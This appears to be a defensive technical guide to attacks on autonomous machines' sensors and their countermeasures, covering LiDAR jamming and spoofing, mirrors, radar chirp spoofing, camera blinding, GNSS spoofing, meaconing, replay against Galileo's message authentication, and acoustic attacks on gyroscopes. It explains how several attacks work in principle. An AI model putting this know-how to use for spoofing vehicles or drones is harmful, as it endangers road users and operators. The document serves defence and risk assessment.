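When an attacker jams a LiDAR, the real reflection may still be in the raw signal. For each measurement, the sensor briefly records how the incoming light rises and falls, picks out a peak and normally discards the rest. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole recording, called the full waveform, and the fact that many modern LiDARs measure in several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it puts the same pattern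 of pulses into every receiver. Real reflections differ between receivers because each laser beam hits a different part of the scene.

An obvious defence is to average the receivers' signals and subtract the average from each one. In simulated attacks on a public driving dataset, with five lasers firing together, this recovered only 38% of the points to within half a metre. The subtraction left some attack pulses in place and weakened some real reflections. The researchers' neural network, PULSAR-Net, instead labels each part of the waveform as background, real reflection or attack, and deletes the attack. It recovered 86% of the points, compared with 3% with no defence.

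They then tested it on a LiDAR they had built with a large manufacturer. Although they had trained the network only on simulated attacks, it restored 92% of the vehicles hidden by a real flood when the sensor was stationary and 73% when the sensor was moving at up to 30 km/h. That is a large improvement on detecting almost nothing, but a car would still need to slow down because it would miss about one in four of the hidden vehicles.

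Most operators cannot yet install the method, because commercial LiDARs rarely give access to the waveform. The network processed about 32 scans per second, which is fast enough for driving, but it ran on a top-end graphics card. Its accuracy also depended on the training data. A version trained on one dataset recovered 90% of the points in that dataset, but only 59% in another. The experiment used an existing type of flood, so it does not show how the network would cope with an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and shapes the pulses to pass for reflections.

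### Disturbing localisation

Many robots find their position by scan matching. The software slides and turns the latest scan until it lines up with a map or with earlier scans, then calculates from that adjustment how far the robot has moved. An attacker can corrupt this estimate by making the scans line up in the wrong place, without imitating any particular object.

Scan matching tolerates a lot of missing or false data, so an attack's effect depends heavily on where it happens. On a street lined with buildings, the robot can still find its position from walls whose data the attacker hasn't altered. In an open area, most of the useful features may lie in one direction, where a single laser can cover them. *SLAMSpoof* defines a score for this vulnerability that an attacker or a defender can calculate along a route. In simulation, removing points from a randomly chosen spot caused an average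 error of 1.1 metres, but a spot chosen using the score caused an error of 14 metres.

In the tests on a real vehicle, removing points caused errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres across three localisation programs, and adding a false wall caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. A car on a local road touches the lane line after drifting only 0.29 metres. The test vehicle was fairly exposed because it located itself by LiDAR alone, and the researchers had limited its range to 50 metres to create more vulnerable places along the course. An operator can use the same score to find the weak stretches of a fixed delivery route, then add landmarks or other position sources there.

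Surrounding buildings offer less protection against a newer attack. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) shapes the false points into a flat wall or a corner and moves it steadily towards or away from the robot. The software soon finds the robot's correct position if the wall is stationary, but a moving wall introduces a new error with every scan. Across three localisation programs in simulation, the attack caused an error of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall. Indoors, with a real VLP-16, it succeeded nearly every time. The 100 indoor trials for each program were repeated runs on recorded sensor data, so they measure the programs' vulnerability more than how reliably someone could carry out the attack in a building.

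Two of the three programs combined LiDAR with motion sensors, which *SLAMSpoof* had suggested as a possible defence, but the attack defeated them too. Combining data from both sensors into one estimate is evidently not enough. Nagata and colleagues had good results in simulation when they kept the two estimates separate and compared them, a form of the cross-checking discussed later.

Scan matching also limits how fast the false wall can move, because it normally ignores a point that has jumped too far since the last scan. With ten scans a second and a limit of one metre, the software discards a wall that moves faster than ten metres per second. Halving the limit halved the speed at which the attack did the most damage. At the signal level, random pulse timing is again the best protection, because the attacker has to know the scan pattern to draw a wall at all. Nagata and colleagues expect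 their attack to be less effective against LiDARs with random timing, but they didn't test one.

### Interference that bypasses the optics

Random timing and fingerprints protect a LiDAR's incoming light, but not its electronics. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024, *PhantomLiDAR*) aimed radio waves at five commercial LiDARs. Wires and circuit tracks inside the sensors acted as aerials and picked up the interference.

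The mildest effect was an error of up to about 10 centimetres in measured distances. In simulation, this lowered the accuracy of five object detectors by at most 8%, so it is unlikely to cause much harm on its own. Removing points was more serious and worked to some degree on all five sensors. It could erase the whole point cloud on two sensors, but only parts of it on the other three, all of which use coded pulses. The researchers also created more than 16,000 false points on the VLP-16, about five times the number they report for earlier laser attacks.

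Some of these effects came from the sensor's own safety system. A LiDAR monitors its temperature, voltage and motor speed, and discards data or shuts down if something seems badly wrong. During the attack, a temperature reading that should have been about 40°C jumped between −200°C and 150°C, and the LiDAR treated its measurements as invalid. The interference made two models shut down, probably because their motors seemed to have almost stopped. They stayed off after the attack ended, until someone restarted them.

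The main limit on the attack is distance. Jin and colleagues hid a car from a detector with the transmitter up to 5.5 metres from the LiDAR, but had to come within 30 to 50 centimetres to switch a sensor off. Aim mattered much less than with a laser, since the attack still worked with the aerial pointed 35 degrees to one side. In tests at under 10 km/h, the attack hid the attackers' car in 87% of frames when the attackers drove close to the victim, and in 84% when they stood at the roadside within four metres. Equipment costing less than $200 was enough for everything except placing false points. A delivery robot is more exposed than a car because people routinely walk up to it.

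Metal shielding keeps the waves out, filters block frequencies the circuit doesn't need, and differential circuits measure the difference between two wires, which cancels interference that affects both equally. Jin and colleagues recommend these measures but didn't test them. The sensors they disrupted had already passed standard interference tests, so certification doesn't guarantee protection against a deliberate attack. A buyer can ask for tests with deliberate interference at close range, and for access to the diagnostic data. An impossible temperature change in that data, such as a LiDAR cooling by 200 degrees in a moment, is good evidence of interference and a reason to treat the fault as a possible attack.

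### Mirrors

A mirror defeats the coding because the returning light is the LiDAR's own, with the right timing and fingerprint. The mirror changes the light's path, but the sensor calculates positions as if the light had travelled straight out and straight back. If a beam hits a mirror 6 metres away and bounces onto a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR reports a surface 11 metres away in the original direction, where there may be nothing.

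Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary flat mirrors to add and remove objects in LiDAR data. In one experiment, they placed a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror between a stationary car and a traffic cone four metres ahead. The cone vanished from the point cloud at every angle they tried. The mirror didn't show up as an obstacle either, because it reflected the light elsewhere, and the driving software marked the space as free.

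For the opposite effect, they placed square mirror tiles at the corner of a junction. With two tiles, Autoware detected an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six, 74%. When Autoware drove the test car at 8 km/h, the false car made it stop. The angle of the mirrors determined when the false car appeared. At 30 degrees, it appeared so late that the test car braked hard in the middle of the turn, while at 60 degrees the test car stopped well before the junction.

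The attacker has to put a mirror in the right place before the machine arrives, and the false object appears only while the machine is at certain distances and angles. The attacker also can't control the false object from moment to moment. But mirrors are cheap (about $60 in this study) and emit no signal that a detector could pick up.

Because the returning pulse is genuine, detecting the attack requires other evidence. Yahia and colleagues added a thermal camera, which showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on a warm road and no trace of the false car. They give only example images, with no detection or false alarm rates. The contrast may disappear on a hot day, and a cold parked car could also blend into the road, so a lack of heat is weak evidence that an object isn't there. Another option is to compare the LiDAR with an ordinary camera or radar, which is covered with the other cross-checks.

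### Radar

Radar also measures echoes, but a typical car radar sends a chirp, a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, instead of timing a single pulse. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and it calculates the distance from the gap between the two frequencies. For example, the echo from an object 30 metres away returns after 0.2 microseconds. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond, the gap is 2 megahertz.

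The radar processes any incoming chirp with the right shape as its own echo. An attacker can receive the chirp, shift its frequency slightly and send it back. In this example, a shift of one megahertz moves the false echo 15 metres nearer or farther, depending on the direction of the shift. The machine then detects a vehicle at the wrong distance, or one that doesn't exist. The attacker needs little power, because a real echo spreads out and weakens on the way to the target and again on the way back, while the false echo travels only one way.

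Speed and direction are harder to fake. A radar measures speed from tiny changes in the reflected wave between one chirp and the next. At the 77 gigahertz that car radars commonly use, the wavelength is about four millimetres, so an attacker who wants a believable speed has to control the fake signal to within a fraction of that. Radar also finds direction by comparing the signal at several antennas. All the false objects from a single transmitter therefore appear in the direction of that transmitter, and a row of vehicles along one line should look suspicious.

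The defence at the signal level is to vary the waveform at random. If the next chirp rises by 12 megahertz per microsecond, the attacker's one-megahertz shift moves the false echo by 12.5 metres instead of 15. The false vehicle therefore jumps by 2.5 metres between chirps, while the real one stays where it was. Alternating rising and falling chirps has a stronger effect, because a shift that moves the false echo nearer on one moves it farther away on the other. The radar can also skip an occasional chirp and keep receiving. Any signal that arrives then can't be an echo of its own chirp, although it may come from another car's radar.

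A radar measures speed by comparing many similar chirps, so one that randomises them has to correct for the changes or accept less accurate speeds. Randomisation also doesn't stop an attacker who returns each chirp immediately and unaltered, since the copy has the right shape. As with LiDAR, that copy can't appear closer than the attacker's device. Randomisation therefore helps most against the most important false echo, an obstacle directly ahead that appears closer than the attacker.

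### Cameras

A camera doesn't send out a signal, so there is no returning signal whose timing or fingerprint can be checked. An attacker can break each of the assumptions a camera relies on: that the light isn't too bright to measure, that the picture shows a single moment, that the lens is still and that nothing covers it.

**Strong light** is the simplest way to attack a camera. A torch or laser aimed at the lens drives some pixels to their maximum, so they show only white. The camera may then reduce its exposure, which darkens the rest of the picture and can hide a person standing well away from the light. Reflections inside the lens can also create bright spots that look like lamps, and some lasers can permanently damage pixels. The attacker needs a line of sight and has to keep the beam on a small, possibly moving lens.

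An optical filter helps if the attacker uses light that the camera doesn't need. Most ordinary cameras block infrared, but designers sometimes leave the filter out to improve night vision. Infrared attacks on those cameras are a particular problem because bystanders can't see the light. No filter can block visible light without also blocking the scene. A camera with a wide dynamic range, which can record very bright and very dark areas together, loses less of the picture to a bright beam, and a second camera facing a slightly different way may escape the beam.

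Blinding a camera is usually easy to detect because it causes large white areas and sudden changes in exposure. Low sun and oncoming headlights cause them too, so false alarms are likely. Whether anyone acts on the detector's warning matters more. Sato and colleagues mention that Tesla's cars show an alert when all three front cameras stop working properly. This helps with mud or a general fault, but blinding only one camera wouldn't trigger the alert.

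An attacker can use **flickering light** against cameras with a rolling shutter, a common design that records the rows of a picture one after another. Suppose a camera takes 20 milliseconds to go through 1,000 rows and exposes each row for one millisecond. A two-millisecond flash from a lamp brightens only about 150 rows, which puts a bright band across the picture. If the lamp flashes fast enough, a person nearby may see only a steady light. A band across a traffic light or a sign can change what the software recognises.

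The attacker has to match the camera's timing, or the band drifts up or down the picture. The lamp also has to be bright enough to show up in daylight. Longer exposures blur the edges of the bands, but they also blur moving objects. The most direct remedy is a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once. A flash then brightens the whole picture, which is less useful to an attacker who wants to change one object. Where replacing the camera is too expensive, small random changes to the start time of each picture make the bands harder to position. Software can also look for bands that run the full width of the image, regardless of the outlines of objects, though some LED street lamps and signs also produce such bands.

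**Sound** can affect cameras with image stabilisation. In these cameras, a small gyroscope measures shaking and a mechanism moves the lens or image sensor to compensate. If sound disturbs the gyroscope, as described earlier, the stabiliser corrects for movement that didn't happen and blurs the picture. The software may then miss an object or mistake it for something else.

The pitch that works depends on the gyroscope model, and the sound has to be loud enough at the camera, which favours a nearby attacker. Cameras without stabilisation aren't vulnerable to this. On stabilised cameras, soft mounts and a sound-absorbing enclosure reduce the effect, and an electronic filter can remove vibrations at higher frequencies than the machine produces. The camera can also compare its gyroscope's readings with those from the robot's navigation gyroscope. If only the camera's gyroscope registers violent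 shaking, it is safer to switch off stabilisation and accept some blur from real movement.

**Tape over the lens** requires no electronics, only a few seconds within reach of the machine. Opaque tape produces a black picture, which any basic check should detect. Translucent tape is harder to detect because the camera still delivers frames at the normal rate, with plausible colours and changing light, but without the detail needed to recognise a person at a distance. A monitor that checks only whether new frames arrive will miss it.

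A camera self-test has to measure image quality. It can compare sharpness and contrast with the camera's usual values, or look for a patch that stays the same while the robot moves. Some robots can see part of their own body, whose edges should always look equally sharp, and a robot that returns to a charging station can check its cameras there against a printed pattern. The station test is more reliable because the distance and lighting are known, but it won't catch tape that someone applies halfway through a delivery. Rain, fog and dirt will also set off the continuous tests. Those alarms are still useful, because a robot that can't see well enough to recognise a person has a problem whatever the cause.

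## Protecting satellite positioning and motion sensors

A LiDAR can expose an imitation by varying the signal it transmits, but a satellite positioning receiver transmits nothing. The receiver does have an advantage over a camera, because satellites can sign their messages. It can also compare its position with the machine's movement, but an attacker can falsify the motion sensors that measure that movement.

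### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time the signal left. The receiver measures when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up (Cockfield, 2026, *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale*), so the signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to arrive. An error of one microsecond in the arrival time changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

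The clock in an ordinary receiver isn't accurate to a microsecond, so the receiver treats its clock error as one more unknown:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

The receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. The clock error is the same in every measurement, so delaying all the signals equally changes the computed clock error but not the computed position. To change the position, an attacker has to change the signals' arrival times relative to each other.

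Civilian signals are easy to imitate because their format is public, so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, and because they are extremely weak when they reach the ground, at less than a thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter one kilometre away needs about 400 million times less power than one 20,000 kilometres away to deliver an equally strong signal. Military signals are encrypted, which makes them much harder to forge.

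### Jumps, carry-offs and rebroadcasts

The simplest attack produces an **abrupt false position**. Strong counterfeit signals, sometimes sent after a burst of jamming, make the receiver lose the real satellite signals and lock on to the false ones. The position jumps, often by kilometres, and the receiver's clock usually jumps with it. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the victim is, so one transmitter can affect every receiver in an area.

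In a **gradual carry-off**, the attacker first sends counterfeit signals that match the real ones at the victim's antenna, then makes them slightly stronger. Once the receiver follows them, the attacker slowly moves the false position away from the true one, without a gap or jump. But the attacker has to know the victim's position and speed precisely, which is difficult when the victim is moving.

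In **meaconing**, an attacker receives genuine satellite signals with one antenna and rebroadcasts them from another. All the signals are delayed equally between the attacker's receiving antenna and the victim, and the victim's receiver treats this delay as an error in its own clock. It therefore calculates the position of the attacker's receiving antenna instead of its own. If the victim is three kilometres from that antenna, its position is wrong by three kilometres and its clock by at least ten microseconds. The attacker doesn't have to forge any signals, but can't choose an arbitrary false position without altering them.

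### Interference in 2025 and 2026

The evidence is best for ships, because larger vessels continuously broadcast their satellite position over a radio system called AIS. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) analysed these broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They predicted each ship's course with a Kalman filter and flagged reports that were more than five kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. A broken transponder or a dishonest crew can cause the same errors on one ship, so the researchers looked for places where many ships had errors at the same time. They found 31 persistent hotspots, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22.

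Those thresholds are suited to detecting crude interference across a region. They would not detect a carry-off that moved a single ship by a few hundred metres, so defenders can't use the study to estimate how common targeted attacks are.

The best-known case is the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. Ships in the area had reported hours of GPS interference the day before, according to the shipping news site gCaptain, and Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false positions at the same location in January. Spoofing is still only the inferred cause. Private analysts made the attribution, and the shipping company had not publicly confirmed it, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

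In March 2026, during the Iran war, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues security advice to merchant ships, counted more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation around the Strait of Hormuz in 24 hours, gCaptain reported. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reported roughly 1,100 affected ships, some of which appeared to be at airports or over a nuclear power plant. By 3 May, JMIC (2026) described the interference as sporadic and below the March level, but it was still reporting recurrent interference in the Gulf in August. These totals include jamming, so they aren't counts of spoofing attacks.

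A false position doesn't prove an attack. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages within an hour. One container ship's broadcast briefly gave its speed as more than 100 knots. All the ships reached port safely. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) calls the position jumps consistent with spoofing, but quotes official minutes that identify a GPS test as the likely cause.

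For aircraft, the trend in satellite-positioning interference depends on the measure. *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, Careen's presentation for the airline association IATA, reports a 60% rise in GPS signal-loss events since 2023. However, signal loss usually results from jamming and doesn't measure how often aircraft received a false position. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft* that the number of spoofing events kept rising through 2025, while the share of flight time affected fell between 2024 and 2025. They suggest that reduced spoofing in Israel may explain the fall.

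The US Federal Aviation Administration lacks the tools to detect spoofing as it happens, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published by the Government Accountability Office in November 2026. It can investigate only after someone reports a problem.

Public evidence of drone spoofing consists mostly of signal patterns and older cases. Romano and colleagues describe false signals that place every receiver at an airport. These probably target consumer drones, many of which are programmed to land if they enter restricted airspace. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists an earlier spoofing attack that disrupted US border patrol drones. In controlled demonstrations, researchers at the University of Texas used targeted attacks to steer a superyacht a mile off course and make an $80,000 drone plummet,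 according to their laboratory's retrospective, RNL (2026).

In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer said that false GPS signals had made it land. This is the most famous case of alleged drone spoofing. The capture is certain, but the spoofing claim rests on Iran's account. Research papers often repeat the claim as fact, but a risk assessment should treat it as unconfirmed.

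Most recorded interference covers whole regions, so a robot working near a port, a military range or a conflict zone may receive false positions even if nobody is targeting it. Its operator should plan for jumps of several kilometres as an ordinary fault. Fewer carry-offs are recorded, partly because they are harder to execute and partly because they are harder to notice.

### What each defence catches

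The main defences check different properties of the signal, and each has a gap.

| Defence | Abrupt false position | Gradual carry-off | Rebroadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Rejects forged messages | Rejects forged messages, but not copies of genuine ones | Rejects old recordings if the receiver's clock is right, but accepts prompt copies |
| Several antennas | Detects a single transmitter | Detects a single transmitter | Detects a single transmitter |
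| Signal-quality checks | Usually detect the jump | May detect distortion while real and false signals overlap | May detect a change in strength or clock error |
| Comparison with movement | Detects large jumps | Detects drifts faster than the motion sensors' own error | Detects a position that doesn't fit the movement |

### Signed messages from Galileo

Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, signs its civilian navigation data through a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite's data come with a short authentication code computed from a secret key, which the system publishes later. The receiver stores both and checks that they match once the key arrives. An attacker trying to forge a current message doesn't yet have the key.

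Once a key is public, anyone can use it to produce valid codes for old messages. The receiver therefore has to reject messages that arrive after their key has been published, which requires knowing the approximate time from a source other than the satellite signal. That time can typically be off by up to 30 seconds.

Galileo's message authentication service, OSNMA, became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed an OSNMA-enabled tachograph, a device that records driving times, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Many existing receivers need only a software update to use it. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers with OSNMA distinguished Galileo's messages from maliciously altered ones in outdoor tests in Norway, but it gives no detection or false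 alarm rates.

The signature covers the content of the message, but the receiver calculates its position from when the message arrives. A rebroadcast signal contains the genuine message and its valid code, so it can pass as long as it isn't too old. A rebroadcast from a few kilometres away adds only microseconds of delay, far below the thirty-second limit. OSNMA provides what the magazine GPS World calls authentication, which establishes where a signal came from, but not integrity, which concerns whether the current position can be trusted.

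The time check also depends on the receiver's clock being correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by falsifying the clock in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*. A commercial receiver with the correct time rejected a recording more than 30 seconds old. After the researchers set the clock back to match, it accepted the recording, and a second commercial model accepted signals from more than two days earlier. Forged signals that used old, published keys also passed the check, so an attacker could choose the false position. The researchers' equipment worked reliably only within about four metres, but they expect stronger equipment to reach farther.

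The weak point was how the receivers got the time: from an unauthenticated internet time server in one case, and from the host computer or an unprotected command in the other. Wang and colleagues recommend authenticated network time, access control on any command that sets the clock, and rejecting sudden backward jumps. A receiver that relies on an internal clock has to be reset from a trusted source before its error exceeds the limit:

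days between resets = permitted clock error ÷ clock error per day

A clock that drifts by half a second a day reaches a 15-second limit after 30 days. A tighter limit gives an attacker less time to replay signals, but the clock must be reset more often. A delivery robot that has been in storage for months should therefore get the time over an authenticated connection before it relies on OSNMA.

OSNMA also does not yet cover GPS. Most receivers combine several satellite systems, so an attacker can leave Galileo's messages alone, or jam them, and forge GPS. An operator needs to know whether the receiver excludes satellites with unsigned messages, gives them less weight or only labels them. A receiver that excludes them will have a position less often, particularly between tall buildings. According to Simon (2026), in *OSNMA definition, status and future developments*, the service aims to provide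 authentication data for at least four satellites in view, the minimum for a position, and its operators plan to authenticate GPS messages too.

An attacker who wants to forward a signed message with almost no delay has to start transmitting each symbol before it has fully arrived, and will sometimes guess the symbol wrong. In *Boundary conditions for snapshot-based spoofing detection using OSNMA unpredictable symbols*, Shahid, Egea-Roca and colleagues (2025) study how a receiver can use the unpredictable symbols to detect this attack.

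Galileo is also preparing a Signal Authentication Service, which began internal testing in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. The satellites transmit a signal with an encrypted code. The receiver records a piece of that signal, gets the code later when a key becomes public, and measures when the code arrived. This prevents an attacker from generating the signal in advance. But an attacker who immediately rebroadcasts the whole signal still transmits the right code, slightly late, so the receiver also needs an accurate clock or evidence of which direction the signal came from.

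### Antennas and signal quality

A receiver with two or more antennas can detect signals from a single spoofing transmitter because they all come from the same place, whereas real satellites are spread across the sky. A signal from the side reaches one antenna slightly before the other, and the delay depends on the signal's direction. The same delay for every supposed satellite is therefore a sign of spoofing. Some antenna arrays can also reduce their sensitivity in the transmitter's direction, which may let the receiver recover the real signals.

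Checking the direction of incoming signals with an antenna array is the best single defence against a rebroadcast, because it works even when the message is genuine. An attacker can defeat it with several transmitters in different directions, but must synchronise them carefully. Reflections from buildings can make real signals appear to come from the wrong direction and cause false alarms. The array also takes up space, adds cost and needs calibration, so it suits a truck or ship better than a small drone.

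A machine with one antenna can tilt it instead. When the antenna tilts, the strengths of the real signals change by different amounts because each satellite is in a different direction, but fake signals from a single transmitter rise and fall together. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) applies this idea, using the signal-to-noise ratio that most receivers already report. A drone tilts as it flies, but a ground robot on a level floor would need a moving antenna.

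Signal-quality checks look for other side effects, such as counterfeit signals that are too strong, too similar in strength or accompanied by a jump in the clock error. A carry-off is hardest to hide at the start, when the receiver picks up both the real and the false version of each signal. The basic GPS code changes about once every microsecond, so two versions less than about 300 metres apart blend together and distort the shape that the receiver normally measures.

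These checks are inexpensive because they use measurements the receiver already makes. They work well against crude attacks but less well against an attacker who matches the expected signal strength and makes changes gradually. Reflections distort the signal, and passing under a bridge changes its strength abruptly, so a threshold that works in an open field may set off constant false alarms in a city. Suppliers who quote a detection rate should therefore also give the false alarm rate from the kind of place where the machine will operate.

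### Comparing the position with the machine's movement

Wheel counts and motion sensors work without satellites, so they can reveal a false position even if the signal looks perfect. Suppose a delivery van is travelling at 10 metres per second and a carry-off moves its false position ahead by an extra 0.5 metres every second. Over one second, the van appears to travel 10.5 metres by satellite and 10 metres by wheel count. Satellite positions normally vary by a metre or more, so a comparison over one second would not reveal the attack.

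After 60 seconds, satellite positioning gives a distance of 630 metres and the wheel sensors give about 600. A 1% error in the wheel measurement would explain only 6 metres of the 30-metre difference. Comparing the totals therefore reveals a drift that was too small to detect in each step.

The van doesn't have to wait a full minute. If it allows six metres for satellite noise, it can raise an alarm when

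0.5 × seconds > 6 + 0.1 × seconds

which happens after 15 seconds, with the position wrong by 7.5 metres. The 0.1 is the wheel error, 1% of 10 metres per second. An attacker who keeps the drift below 0.1 metres per second will never trigger this alarm, but needs ten minutes to move the position by 60 metres. The comparison therefore limits how fast an attacker can move the machine's position, and a machine on a long journey also needs an occasional fixed reference, such as a landmark on a map.

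For this check to work, the wheel total must remain independent of the satellite position during the comparison. Many vehicles use satellite fixes to correct their estimate of wheel size, and a system that does this continuously could treat the attacker's drift as a calibration error and adjust the wheel size to match. The van must also check its direction. If the false position drifts sideways at the same rate, the distance travelled changes by only about 0.1%, but the apparent direction of travel is off by nearly three degrees. A gyroscope can detect that error, but wheel counts alone may not.

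Machines that check their positions against each other also need a fixed reference. If an attacker shifts every drone in a swarm by the same amount, the distances between them remain correct, so comparing them won't reveal the attack. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) treats this as a structural blind spot and proposes absolute anchors as the defence. An attacker may also be able to take over a position estimate that combines satellite signals with other sensor data, which the section on cross-checking covers.

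### Detectors that learn from motion data

Several research groups have trained models to find mismatches between position and movement. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes work at East Texas A&M University that used a public dataset of 96 real drone flights. In 42 flights the drone operated normally, and in the other 54 it was subjected to controlled spoofing, with either one fixed false location or false coordinates that changed over time. The models received no satellite signal measurements, so they had to detect the attack from how fast, in what direction and for how long the drone moved.

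The researchers compared eight models and set aside 22 whole flights for testing. Splitting a flight between training and testing would inflate the scores, because neighbouring moments in a flight are very similar. The best models had already learned general patterns from large collections of data recorded over time. With only ten consecutive readings, one of them, Chronos, scored 97.5% on a measure that combines the share of abnormal sequences a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

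This is a strong result for so little data, but it doesn't include the false alarm rate. If half the test sequences were abnormal, and Chronos caught 97.5% of them with 97.5% of its alarms correct, it would raise an alarm on 2.5% of normal sequences. At one check per second, that is a false alarm every 40 seconds on average, so a drone would need several alarms in a row before it acted. The study used recorded flights, and live checks are still to come. The 97.5% figure also combines the fixed and changing locations. An adaptive attacker who matched the drone's real movement more closely would be a harder test.

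*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers slow attacks on cars. On one dataset, its model raised false alarms in 0.9% of normal cases and missed 4.3% of attacks. On another, the figures were 3.2% and 2.7%. A standard model missed fewer attacks on the second dataset (1.7%) but raised more false alarms (6.8%). Which model is better depends on what the car does after an alarm.

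Speed of detection also matters because the position error grows until the alarm. *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection* (Chen, Zhou and Xue, 2026) used a running average weighted towards recent readings to find slow trends in a quadcopter's sensor data, which cut the time to detect a drift from 119 steps to 39. If the false position moves at a constant rate, the drone is about a third as far off course when it reacts as it would be with the slower detection.

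### How sound and radio waves mislead motion sensors

All of these comparisons depend on correct readings from the motion sensors. Most robots and drones use tiny mechanical sensors etched into a chip. An accelerometer contains a small mass on springs and measures how far the mass moves when the machine speeds up or tilts. A gyroscope keeps a mass vibrating in one direction. When the machine turns, the mass also moves sideways, and the chip converts that movement into a rate of rotation.

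Sound can shake these parts if it matches their resonant frequency, at which small repeated pushes build up into a large movement. The vibration is usually much faster than any movement of the machine, but software can't always filter it out, because the chip takes readings only at intervals and this can make a fast vibration look slow. If the chip takes 100 readings per second, a vibration at 101 cycles per second looks the same as one at 1 cycle per second, and no later filter can separate the two. A vibration at exactly 100 cycles per second looks like a constant turn or push.

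Radio waves can induce false voltages in the wiring, as they do in a LiDAR. Interference on the digital connection between the sensor and the flight computer can also corrupt readings or stop them from arriving. A checksum, a short code that reveals transmission errors, detects the corrupted readings but not the false voltages.

Small errors in these sensors grow quickly because the machine adds them up over time. If a gyroscope attack puts a drone's tilt estimate off by one degree, part of gravity registers as a sideways acceleration of 0.17 metres per second squared. The position error is half the acceleration times the time squared, so a drone without satellite positioning would be off by about 9 metres after 10 seconds and 300 metres after a minute. The drone may crash long before that, because it uses the gyroscope to stay level. However, sound attacks need a fairly loud source near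 the sensor, and controlling the reading precisely is much harder than disturbing it.

In simulations, Romano and colleagues fed false satellite data to an autonomous fixed-wing aircraft. With false circular tracks, every crash involved an aircraft that took its heading from the satellites, and most were stalls. In one set of trials, the aircraft crashed after 56 to 207 seconds, depending on the false location. No aircraft with a true heading crashed, although a false position could still misdirect it. The model was an F-16 with no sensor errors or cross-checks, so the times don't transfer to a small drone. The result still supports giving any flying machine a heading source that doesn't depend on satellites, and protecting that source.

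Physical isolation is the first protection for motion sensors. The soft mounts, sound-absorbing enclosures and metal shielding that help protect cameras and LiDARs also help here, though foam traps heat and a mount that is too soft delays the sensor's response to real movement. An electronic filter can remove fast vibrations before the chip takes its readings, which can make them look like slow movement. Randomly varying the time between readings also helps, because the vibration then looks like noise instead of a steady turn. Buyers can't add either feature to a finished chip, so they need to consider both when choosing a sensor.

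Extra motion sensors add protection if their designs differ. Many drones carry two or three in case one breaks, but identical models resonate at nearly the same frequency, so one sound can mislead all of them in the same way. Sensors of different designs usually resonate at different frequencies. All parts of a rigid machine rotate at the same rate, so two gyroscopes should agree wherever they are mounted. Accelerometers in different places need a correction before their readings can be compared, because the one farther from the center of a turn accelerates more.

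When two motion sensors disagree, the mismatch reveals a problem but does not show which one is wrong. A third sensor of a different design can show which reading is false, or the machine can compare both readings with data from its wheels or camera. Strong radio interference may still affect every sensor on a small circuit board, and an attacker can play several sound frequencies at once, though it is difficult to make different sensors report the same false movement. The most useful test applies sound and radio interference to the assembled machine while it moves, because the frame and enclosure can weaken or amplify what reaches the chip.

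## Securing the data path between the sensor and the agent

Shielding, filters and signal checks protect a reading until it becomes digital. The reading then passes through cables, networks and programs, where an attacker can falsify it by sending, altering or holding back messages. Cryptography can stop most of these attacks, but many links don't use it by default, and it depends on clocks and keys that also need protection.

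### Who can write to each link

Many of these links accept data from anything connected to them, because their designers assumed that every connected device would be trustworthy.

| Link | Who can write to it by default | Available protection |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring between a sensor and its controller | Any chip on the same wires | Sealed housing, regular checks of the sensor's settings |
| CAN, the most common vehicle bus | Any controller on the bus | Message authentication, gateways between networks |
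| Automotive Ethernet | Any device that the switches let in | Link encryption, message authentication |
| ROS 2, a widely used robot middleware | Any program that can reach the robot's network | Secure ROS 2 |
| Network cameras | Anyone who has the camera's password or controls a device on an unencrypted path | Encrypted streams, signed video |
| Cloud telemetry | Anyone with the robot's or the service's credentials | Encrypted connections with certificates at both ends, signed messages |
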